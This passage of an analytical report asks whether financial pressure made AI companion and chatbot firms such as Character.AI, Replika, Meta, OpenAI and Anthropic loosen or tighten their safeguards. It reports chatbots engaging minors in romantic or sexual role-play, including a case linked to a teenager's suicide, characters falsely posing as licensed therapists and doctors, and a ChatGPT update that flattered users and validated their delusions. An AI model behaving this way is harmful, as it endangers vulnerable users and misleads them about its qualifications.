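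| Per month | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing costs | $13.8m | $10m | $7.0m (January to August) |
| Subscription revenue | $0.6m (January) | Not reported | $2.8m (August) |
| Advertising revenue | None | $0.5m (July) | $2.5m (August) |

Total revenue peaked at $5.3m in August 2026, but the company still made an operating loss of $8m to $9m that month, so its costs must have been about $13m to $14m. Computing and pay averaged about $9.5m a month that year, which leaves roughly $4m to $5m for everything else, including lawyers and marketing.

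Adams described the August loss as an improvement. The company had moved to cheaper processors and cut staff. It had also stopped building its own models from scratch and begun adapting open-weight ones, which anyone can download. It introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Many employees quit because they doubted the company would last.

Character.AI had $59.4m in the bank when it filed for bankruptcy, according to *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026). At its spending rate of $8.5m a month, that would have lasted about seven months. The company had raised $150m at a valuation of $1bn in 2023, but it could not raise more because lawsuits and regulators had put investors off, which left it under funding stress. The company's filings, as described in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026),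 indicate that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

The app had about 12 million monthly users. Computing cost about 58 cents per user each month, and revenue never exceeded 44 cents, so the company lost money on the average user even before paying its staff. It therefore had less reason than ChatGPT's managers had in 2025 to keep everyone talking for as long as possible, and in 2026 it cut how much free users could chat.

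### From an open product to a ban for teenagers

Character.AI was most permissive when it could easily raise money. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google decided not to release. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Google held it back over unresolved safety concerns, and that both men knew this. In a 2023 interview, Shazeer said large companies worried about products that "can say anything", and that a start-up could move faster. He and De Freitas launched Character.AI in September 2022 and let users create almost any character they liked.

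Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a sexual and romantic relationship with one of Character.AI's chatbots. His mother sued that October, and other families followed. The Texas Attorney General opened an investigation into how Character.AI and fourteen other companies protected minors. In January 2026, Character.AI settled several of the families' cases for undisclosed sums.

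On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November. They could still use other features, including a new one, Stories, in which they choose characters and set up a scenario.

Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, becoming the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The state alleged that the Stories feature exposed minors to explicit relationships and violence, and that children could get back into open-ended chat by entering a false birth date. The company said it had introduced age checks. If Kentucky is right, the company had tightened its written policy much more than its product.

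Later that year the company added stricter age verification and new content filters, along with more advertising and the limits on free use. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes hundreds of furious posts on the app's Reddit forum about the guardrails as well as the advertisements.

### Why tighten while losing money?

Ending teenagers' conversations probably cost the company little. About 2.1 million of its 21 million American accounts belonged to people who said they were under 18. If they supplied a tenth of revenue, the ban would have cost about $0.5m a month even at the company's peak. If they also accounted for a tenth of its 2025 computing bill, the ban would have saved $1m a month. The ban may therefore have saved money overall, although the saving would have been smaller if teenagers chatted less than adults, moved to Stories or lied about their age. The company also lost users who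 might have become paying adults.

The legal danger was much larger. Lawsuits hurt Character.AI long before any verdict, through legal bills and by scaring away investors. Shavell's argument about firms that cannot pay for the harm they do would predict too little care from a company this small, but it leaves out these earlier losses because it covers only the final judgment. Insurers reimbursed the company for some settlements, which should have made it less afraid of them, but insurance did not make up for the lost investors.

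A shortage of money could therefore have encouraged the company to tighten its safeguards, since it needed to look less risky to investors or a buyer. No public document shows that its managers reasoned this way, and they may simply have decided that the product was unsafe for teenagers. The timing suggests that legal and political pressure mattered more than money. Character.AI had always struggled to make a profit, so that doesn't explain why it acted in October 2025. By then the lawsuits had been accumulating for a year, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had demanded information on companion chatbots in September. The day before the announcement, two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

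Financially healthier companies responded to the same legal pressure. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reported in May that some companies had begun to change their practices in case states investigated them. One would expect this if the threat of liability, more than a lack of cash, was driving the changes.

### Did advertising or cheaper models weaken protection elsewhere?

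Advertising gave Character.AI the same incentive to prolong conversations that it gave OpenAI. The average active user spent about two hours a day on the app. But each user brought in only about 21 cents a month in advertising and cost 58 cents in computing, so longer conversations would have been profitable only if the extra advertising revenue covered the extra computing cost. xAI used its companions' instructions to hold people's attention, but there is no public evidence that Character.AI changed its characters for that purpose.

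In February 2026 some users found advertisements in the middle of their chats. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), a volunteer moderator said the team knew of the problem, and it may have been a bug. The app also relied partly on users to screen advertisements by asking them to report offensive ones, which does little for a child who has already seen one.

The better-documented objections to advertising concern privacy. In October 2026, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia gave the bankruptcy court nine conditions for any sale, according to Rijo (2026), *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. They wanted a user's refusal of targeted advertising to apply to the whole account instead of a single device, and a ban on training models on conversations beyond what users had agreed to. These conditions would protect users' privacy without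 limiting what a chatbot says.

The effect of cheaper models is harder to judge. An open-weight model comes with whatever safety training its developer gave it, and Character.AI's own training could have strengthened or weakened that. Finding out would require sending the old and new models the same messages about self-harm, sex and violence and comparing the replies, and nobody has published such a test. One user told 404 Media that the new model felt "lobotomized" and generic, but a cheaper model, a stricter filter or both could explain that.

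Some savings need not have affected safety, because they need not have changed the models' replies. In January 2026 the company and its suppliers halved the cost of each token (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes) by running the models more efficiently, according to Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*.

Outside the teenage ban, the company's clearest failure concerns characters posing as professionals. Kentucky complained in January 2026 that characters calling themselves therapists and doctors were giving mental health advice to minors. Pennsylvania went to court in May over characters that claimed to hold medical licences. In October the coalition of states was still asking the company to remove characters posing as therapists, doctors and lawyers. Users can create such a character in minutes, so keeping them off the app requires people or software to check continually.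 Staff cuts may have made that harder, but the problem began before the worst of them, and the company may never have dealt with it properly.

### The December auction

The company warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would shut the platform if nobody bid to keep it running. On 14 November it chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been incorporated the day before and offered $10m. The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge required it to name the backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

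Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the $10m deal placed no privacy limits on the buyer. Forty-two attorneys general tried to stop the deal. They said Character.AI had promised users never to sell their data, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid worth more than $32m. The bid included $24.7m in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20m, mainly for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology. Just over a year earlier, Disney had ordered Character.AI to remove Disney characters, complaining that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative.

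Adults' accounts and conversations will go to the new owner so that users can keep chatting. Under-18s' data will not be transferred, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The states' objections probably helped to produce this concession, but it protects only children whom the company has recorded as children. A 15-year-old who gave a false birth date to get around the ban would count as an adult, and the buyer would receive their conversations. If children held one in twenty of the other 19 million American accounts, they would hold about 950,000.

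In the same statement, the buyer promised to maintain the company's "high safety and privacy standards". At the start of December the court had not yet approved the sale, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December. If the losses continue at their August rate, within about four months the new owner will have lost as much as it bid. It will then have to raise revenue, cut costs or both, and a general promise would not stop it from spending less on moderators. The states' specific conditions, such as effective age checks, would be easier to enforce if the judge wrote them into the sale order.

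### Replika's retreat and partial return

Luka, a San Francisco company, owns Replika. By early 2023, Replika's subscribers paid about $70 a year for features that included a romantic partner, and many used the chatbot for erotic role-play. Reuters reported that about 250,000 of Replika's 2 million users were paying. If they all paid the annual price, subscriptions brought in about $17.5m a year.

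On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that Replika had no real age check, gave sexual replies unsuitable for children, and could harm emotionally fragile people. Luka faced a fine of up to €20m or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

Within days, users in other countries found their chatbots refusing erotic conversation and changing the subject. Many described the change as losing a partner. Moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services. Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said that Replika had never been meant for erotic chat, but users pointed out that the company's ads had been sexually suggestive. In late March, Luka let only people who had joined before 1 February go back to the earlier version.

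The Italian order explains only part of the removal. It applied only in Italy and did not require Luka to stop adults elsewhere from having erotic conversations. An effective age check would have addressed the authority's complaint about children more directly. Luka may have feared similar orders in other countries, or the order may have hastened a change Luka already wanted to make. Given the close timing, the order probably had some influence.

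Pressure from paying customers better explains why Luka brought back erotic role-play. Italy had not withdrawn its objections by late March, but subscribers had been complaining for weeks, and some had asked for refunds. Luka also restored the feature only to the users most likely to leave without it. If it had mainly wanted new revenue, it would have offered the feature to new subscribers as well. If a tenth of subscribers had cancelled, Luka would have lost about $1.75m a year.

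Luka is private, and there is no public evidence that it was running out of cash in 2023. Its partial return to looser limits is therefore evidence of how a company responds to a threat to existing revenue, not to funding stress. The case also shows that tightening safeguards abruptly can hurt users. Some of the people the Italian authority considered fragile were attached to the behaviour Luka removed, and they might have been hurt less if Luka had warned them and withdrawn it gradually.

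Italy fined Luka, which makes Replika, €5m in 2025. The authority found that when it issued its 2023 order, the company had no proper legal basis for using people's data and no way to keep children out. It also found the age checks Luka had since added deficient. Replika has outlasted its larger rival. Sacra notes that Replika earns more per user than Character.AI because it depends more on subscriptions.

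### Which safeguards survive a shortage of money?

Liability is most likely to outweigh lost revenue when the people a safeguard restricts bring in little money. Character.AI had few teenage users, and their conversations cost money to serve. Their families could sue in American courts, and the resulting publicity frightened investors. Replika's users who wanted erotic chat were paying customers, and the formal order came from one country. Replika risked a fine larger than a year's subscription revenue, but that fine was uncertain and in the future, while cancellations would have reduced revenue immediately. This comparison covers only two companies, so it is better treated as a prediction to test on others.

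Some safeguards also cost more to maintain than others. Once engineers have blocked open-ended chat for accounts registered to under-18s, keeping the block in place costs very little, but finding fake doctors, investigating complaints and catching children who lie about their age costs money every month. A company near failure may therefore keep a strict rule but lose the ability to enforce it.

Character.AI had 86 full-time employees at the end of September 2026. By mid-October, 66 of them had accepted jobs at Disney and 18 people remained on the payroll. The company expected only eight of the 18 to stay until the end of the case. Six of the 18 worked on safety, which is a large share, but that was one safety employee for every 2 million monthly users.

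Character.AI kept its product running while most of its staff left, whereas Akorn dismissed its staff and shut down. If the sale closes on 31 December as planned, Character.AI's app will have run without most of the company's staff for about eleven weeks.

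## Do companies with plenty of money loosen their safeguards too?

Character.AI tightened its most important safeguard while it was losing money. The opposite case matters just as much, because financial pressure predicts little if rich companies loosen their safeguards as often as poor ones. Meta, Google and Anthropic all relaxed important rules while they had plenty of cash, but only Meta's rules were about how a chatbot talks to its users. Google dropped a pledge not to build certain kinds of technology, and Anthropic changed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could help cause a catastrophe.

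### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 the Reuters reporter Horwitz revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it to decide which replies were acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. They also allowed it to give false medical information. They did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, and according to the document, the permitted replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

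Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine and removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, which is hard to reconcile with approval by so many departments. In *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, the American senator Markey complained that Meta had revised the rules only after Reuters made them public.

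A permissive rule counts as a loosening only if it replaced a stricter one. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the decision, reported that Meta had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. They said Zuckerberg had pushed for looser limits to make the chatbots more engaging. Meta denied that he had resisted adding safeguards.

Documents from New Mexico's lawsuit accusing Meta of failing to protect children include a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024. In it, staff recorded that Zuckerberg wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and wanted adults to be able to have "racier" conversations about sex. In March 2024, two employees wrote to each other that he had rejected parental controls and that colleagues were working on romantic chatbots for under-18s, according to DZRH's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex talking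 chatbots for minors*. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, but that managers had refused and called it Zuckerberg's decision.

Stone replied that the same documents showed Zuckerberg ordering that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users, and Meta accused New Mexico of "cherry picking". Both accounts could be true, since Zuckerberg could have opposed explicit conversations with children and still rejected a control that would have helped parents prevent them. But the evidence about parental controls is second-hand, and declining to add a safeguard is different from removing one. The role-play exception is a clearer example of loosening, although its exact date is not public.

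Meta had plenty of money. On 1 February 2024, less than three weeks before the meeting, it reported that its quarterly profit had tripled to $14bn and announced its first dividend. Its market value rose by $197bn the next day, then the largest one-day gain by any American company.

Meta may still have been under target pressure. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, Zuckerberg told staff that he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on chatbots. Gizmodo's *Meta Told AI to Go Ahead and Be ‘Sensual’ With Kids* also described Meta as cutting corners to catch up in AI, but that was a commentator's inference. Documents from a copyright case show that in 2024 Meta forecast that generative AI would bring in $2bn to $3bn in 2025, less than 2% of its annual revenue at the time, and at least $460bn in 2035. A team expected to meet that forecast could be under great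 pressure to win users even though its product hardly affected Meta's current profits.

Meta was also rich when it later tightened its limits for teenagers, with revenue up by more than a fifth in 2025. In late August 2025 it said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers. In October it announced parental controls, and in January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. Publicity and lawsuits explain these changes much better than Meta's finances do.

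At the trial, New Mexico presented internal tests in which Meta's chatbots failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation nearly 70% of the time, according to *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*. Meta replied that it had not launched the product it tested. Testers in such tests also try to provoke failures, so the figure does not describe ordinary conversations.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

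In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on software that analysed drone footage for the US military. Google responded by publishing AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but no longer names uses it will refuse. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security and other aims.

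On the same day, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported a quarterly profit of $26.5bn, up 28% on a year earlier. Its cloud business grew by 30%, slightly less than analysts had forecast, and Alphabet's shares dropped by about 7% the next day. Google published the new principles before investors reacted, and must have drafted them earlier still, but someone who matched events by month could record the missed forecast and the loosening together.

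The immediate revenue was also tiny for Google. In July 2025 the US defence department gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200m each, or about 0.06% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. Google may have hoped for much larger contracts later, or for the government's goodwill, but neither motive depends on being short of money.

Google's removal of the pledge shows that a rich company may abandon a voluntary promise, but it did not loosen a behavioural safeguard. The pledge limited what Google would build and for what purpose. Removing it did not make Gemini, Google's chatbot, any more likely to flirt with a teenager or encourage a user's delusions.

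### Anthropic's conditions for delaying a dangerous model

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon. A separate Usage Policy covers what customers may do with Claude.

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Under version 3.0 of the policy (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), if Anthropic believes it has a significant lead over competitors, it will delay a dangerous model until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but it may stop waiting if it loses that lead.

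If Anthropic had trained a model that could help someone plan a biological attack before its defences against theft were ready, the original commitment would have required it to pause, whatever its rivals were doing. Under the new one, it could go ahead if a rival was about to release an equally capable model.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement: tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had reached a dangerous level, governments had been slow to regulate, and a company acting alone might be unable to provide some of the strongest protections. It also cited "heightened competition" in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The new policy weakened Anthropic's promise to stop, but it also made the company more open about the risks by adding regular risk reports, a public safety roadmap and reviews by outsiders.

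Many critics saw this as a broken promise. The blogger Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now expected Anthropic to make an effort on safety but not to let it interfere much with its business plans. Mowshowitz also considered it oversimplified but not wrong for a Wall Street Journal headline to report that Anthropic was dialling back its commitments because of competitive pressure.

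Some of the argument concerns what Anthropic had originally promised. From late 2024, Anthropic reserved the right in its policy to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The 2026 revision made competitors' behaviour central to the policy. Despite the earlier exception, one participant in a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong maintained that the old policy was clearly unconditional, and that Anthropic's employees had never described it as depending on other companies.

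Anthropic had plenty of money at the time. Twelve days earlier it had announced a $30bn funding round at a valuation of $380bn. Its revenue rose from $1.4bn in the third quarter of 2025 to $4.7bn in the first quarter of 2026. No known document shows it was missing a target. It feared falling behind, but it had faced strong rivals since before it wrote the original policy.

Release decisions are one layer at which behavioural safeguards can loosen, but the revision affects them only for models that could contribute to a catastrophe. No public evidence suggests that Claude became more flattering that week or more willing to discuss methods of self-harm. A study of everyday product behaviour should therefore exclude the revision.

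### The dispute with the defence department

In the same week, Anthropic refused to relax a different set of rules. The US defence department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). On 27 February, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The defence department then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that could also discourage military contractors from using Claude.

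The direct cost was a contract worth up to $200m, but Anthropic feared losing far more. Its finance chief told a court in March that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by as much as several billion dollars. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October, it still warned that customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts.

The legal dispute was also unresolved. In August a district court had largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. But a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

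Anthropic's total revenue kept growing quickly. It might have grown faster without the dispute, but the publicity also attracted customers. Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps within days of Trump's announcement. Anthropic could not have known whether the gains would outweigh the losses, and it kept its limits when the threatened loss was large.

Anthropic's wealth probably made it easier to refuse the department's terms. The $30bn it had raised that month was 150 times the contract's maximum value. A company with only enough cash for four months might have accepted, as the hypothesis would predict. But Anthropic's managers also had strong views on surveillance and weapons, and nobody can know whether they would still have refused with less money.

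Hours after Trump's announcement, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the department's classified networks. It said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract also allowed the department to use the models for all lawful purposes, so critics asked whether the limits added anything to existing law. Within days OpenAI strengthened the wording on surveillance of Americans. Altman admitted the hurried announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

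OpenAI had announced its $110bn funding round that same day, so it had no urgent need for the department's money. It was missing sales targets in early 2026, but no public evidence connects the missed targets to the agreement. It had removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, two years earlier. Like Google's old pledge, the terms Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated concern who may use a model and for what, so they provide little evidence about the limits on ChatGPT or Claude in conversations with the public.

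### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's share offering is a useful test because a company preparing to sell shares has reason to present itself as a good business as well as a safe one. It filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed on 19 November. Investors bought about $81bn of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's funds on hand before the sale at $131bn. An amended filing of 2 November added third-quarter results, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes them in detail.

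| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7bn | $1.7bn loss |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn | $1.0bn profit |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn | $0.6bn loss |

The third-quarter loss included a non-cash charge of $2bn for matching employees' donations. Anthropic had also paid a high price for $5bn of computing power rented at short notice. It was not short of funding, but it had promised to spend about $895bn, mostly on computing, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic will have to keep growing to meet those commitments, however much cash it has today.

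Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that this growth could conflict with safety. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the company said its growth depends on having the best models, whose abilities might "advance more rapidly" than its ability to develop and test safety measures. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Shavell's argument applies even to very rich companies when the potential harm is that large.

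Such warnings protect a company from later shareholder lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of how it will behave. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had, if anything, played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to look more like a normal company.

Anthropic's legal structure could offer some protection from investors. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders would therefore struggle to force Anthropic to loosen Claude's safeguards. But they can still sell their shares, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026)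 noted that the public benefit status might lead some investors to value the company less highly. Founder control also doesn't guarantee strict limits, as Musk's control of xAI shows.

Anthropic also changed its account of catastrophic risk between the filing and the listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress. On 2 November the company wrote that it might meet this threshold imminently, and on 10 November that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models. Meeting the threshold triggers plans for closer monitoring of AI development and more security research, so the announcement did not loosen safeguards. It may not have been bad news for investors either, since faster research is much of what they were paying for.

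### Claude's rules around the share sale

The Usage Policy relates more closely to everyday behaviour. Anthropic published a new version on 8 October, and it took effect on 12 November, a week before the listing. The new version relaxed some rules. It no longer bans all personalised targeting of voters, and it no longer lists journalism among the high-risk uses that carry extra requirements, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. But Anthropic also banned networks of fake websites built to influence search engines and AI answers, and added controls for when Claude takes physical actions on its own.

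There are good reasons to doubt that the share sale caused the changes, despite the suspicious timing. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes the revision as an annual one that mostly clarifies existing rules, and says that the company has refined its limits on political content in every version. The new rules also took effect nine days after the US midterm elections of 3 November. A company hoping for quick revenue from political campaigns would have relaxed its rules before the vote.

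The two relaxations change what customers may use Claude for, but they don't make it more permissive about sex, self-harm or emotional dependence. A campaign that targets voters could still harm people who never chose to use Claude. The written rules cannot show whether Claude's replies also changed around the time of the offering.

### Which cases count against the hypothesis?

| Case | Finances at the time | Kind of rule | Bearing on the hypothesis |
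|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot rules | Large profits, but fear of missing a new market | Product behaviour | Against funding stress and weak sentiment as explanations |
| Google's AI principles | Large profits | Permitted uses | Outside its scope |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Record funding and fast growth | Catastrophic risk | Outside its scope |
| Anthropic's refusal of the defence department's terms | Record funding and fast growth | Permitted uses | Outside its scope |
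| OpenAI's defence agreement | New funding, but missed sales targets | Permitted uses | Outside its scope |
| Anthropic's Usage Policy | Ample cash before a share sale | Mostly permitted uses | Little, because it both relaxed and tightened rules |

Meta is the only clear counterexample. It allowed its chatbots to behave in ways that could harm children, though it could easily have paid for stricter limits. Meta also loosened its moderation of Facebook and Instagram in January 2025, while its profits were rising, but that change applied to social media posts rather than an AI product.

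As with xAI, whether Meta is also evidence against target pressure as a predictor depends on whether fear of falling behind rivals counts as target pressure. Almost every AI company has that fear almost all the time. If it counts, Anthropic was under target pressure in February 2026 while its revenue was soaring, and it is hard to find quarters without pressure for comparison. A stricter definition would require a specific goal and evidence that managers expected to miss it. No such evidence about Meta's chatbots is public, so under that definition Meta loosened its safeguards without any of the three kinds of financial pressure.

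## Does the link hold when the cases are counted together?

Counted together, the AI cases do not show that companies loosen their safeguards more often under financial pressure. On a strict definition of pressure the pattern even runs the other way, although there are far too few cases to conclude much from that. The count depends on four rules:

- Each row is a dated change in what an AI product says or does to its users. Rules about weapons, surveillance and catastrophic risks don't count, and neither does OpenAI's adult mode, which never launched.
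- Related changes in the same direction share a row, and changes in opposite directions get separate rows.
- "Looser" includes the removal of needless restrictions.
- Pressure requires evidence of funding stress, a specific missed goal or weak investor sentiment. An asterisk marks rows where the answer would change if a fear of falling behind rivals, or of losing customers, also counted.

A dagger marks rows whose direction is disputed.

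| Company and date | Change | Layer | Direction | Pressure | Did pressure come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Removes erotic role-play | Training or filters | Tighter | None known | – |
| Replika, March 2023 | Restores it for existing users | Training or filters | Looser | None known* | – |
| OpenAI, February 2025 | Widens what ChatGPT may discuss | Written policy | Looser | None | – |
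| OpenAI, April 2025 | Releases a flattering update | Training, release | Looser | None | – |
| Meta, by April 2025 | Allows romantic role-play | Written policy | Looser | None* | – |
| xAI, mid-2025 | Trains Grok on sexual material, adds companions | Training, release | Looser | None* | – |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Releases GPT-5, which validates users less | Training | Tighter† | None | – |
| Meta, August 2025 to January 2026 | Restricts teenagers' chats | Training, access | Tighter | None* | – |
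| OpenAI, October 2025 | Brings back a warmer tone | Training | Looser | Target | Unclear |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Improves replies to people in distress | Training, written policy | Tighter | Target | Unclear |
| Character.AI, October 2025 | Announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s | Written policy, age checks | Tighter† | Funding | Yes |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | Adds rules for teenagers' chats | Written policy | Tighter | Target | Yes |
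| xAI, December 2025 | Lets X users alter photographs of real people | Release | Looser | None* | – |
| xAI, January 2026 | Restricts that feature | Filters, access | Tighter | None* | – |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Retires GPT-4o | Release | Tighter | Target | Yes |
| Character.AI, 2026 | Adds filters and stricter age verification | Filters, age checks | Tighter | Funding | Yes |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Launches a version for teenagers | Training, age checks | Tighter | None | – |

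OpenAI's actions in October 2025 are mixed evidence for the hypothesis. That was the month of its "Code Orange", and the company restored a warmer tone, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports. But OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 3 October it began releasing an update that helped GPT-5 recognise distress. On 27 October it extended its written rules on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, and discouraged replies that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the chatbot. In December, 17 days after Altman declared a "code red", OpenAI added rules against sexualised or violent role-play with teenagers.

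| Definition of pressure | Share of changes that were looser, under pressure | Share that were looser, without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 of 6 (17%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| Broad, counting the asterisked rows as pressure | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

If pressure also has to come clearly before the change, four changes count as made under pressure on the strict definition, and all four tightened safeguards. On the broad definition, pressure makes almost no difference.

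The table gives every change equal weight, which is hard to defend. The retirement of GPT-4o affected very few users, while xAI's photo editor produced millions of sexualised images.

### How little a small table can prove

Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce a pattern in a small table. Take eight invented episodes, four under pressure and four not, in which companies loosened a safeguard four times. If pressure made no difference, the four loosenings would be equally likely to fall on any four of the eight episodes. There are 70 ways to choose four episodes from eight, and only one of them puts every loosening under pressure. The probability of that perfect split is therefore

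1 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.014.

Researchers usually treat a probability below 0.05 as statistically significant, so this would pass.

Now allow one exception on each side, so that companies loosened a safeguard in three of the four episodes under pressure and one of the four without it. There are four ways to choose the three and four ways to choose the one, which makes 16 arrangements. The test asks for the probability of a pattern at least this strong, so it also includes the perfect split:

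(16 + 1) ÷ 70 = 17 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.24.

Chance alone would produce a result that fits the hypothesis this well about one time in four. Both figures are one-sided, meaning they count only patterns in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

A disagreement about one company's finances can also break the perfect split. If one of the four pressured episodes was not in fact under pressure, three pressured episodes remain, all of them loosenings. Of the 56 ways to choose three episodes from eight, four contain only loosenings, so the probability of getting this result by chance is 4 ÷ 56, or about 0.07, which is no longer significant. In the real table, the finances are disputed in six rows.

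On the strict definition, the test gives a probability of about 0.16 that so few of the loosenings in the real cases would fall under pressure by chance, so the table is also poor evidence that pressure makes companies stricter. On the broad definition, the probability is about 0.69 that chance would produce a pattern at least as favourable to the hypothesis that pressure predicts looser safeguards.

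Even these figures overstate the strength of the evidence, because the test assumes that the episodes are independent. OpenAI accounts for eight of the 17 rows, and the same managers made many of those decisions.

### The rows that are missing

The table contains only changes that became public. Journalists have a reason to look for loosened safeguards at a company that is missing its targets, but may overlook them at a thriving one. Suppose ten troubled companies and ten healthy ones each loosen a safeguard. If reporters uncover eight of the changes at the troubled companies and four at the healthy ones, pressure will appear to double the number of loosened safeguards even though it had no effect.

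Company announcements create a bias in the other direction, because companies advertise new protections more readily than the removal of old ones. They announced nearly all the tightenings in the table, but journalists revealed Meta's exemption for romantic role-play and xAI's change to its training. Some loosenings are also accidental and brief. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to a small model, o4-mini, after less than a week because its monitoring had detected more flagged content, and its release notes cover the episode in one sentence.

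Some AI developers disclose much less than others. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored them on disclosure in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average was 40 out of 100, well below the previous year's, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Stanford HAI's article of the same title reports that xAI scored 14 and disclosed nothing about its models' risks or how it reduces them. A table built from public records will therefore miss more changes at xAI than at OpenAI.

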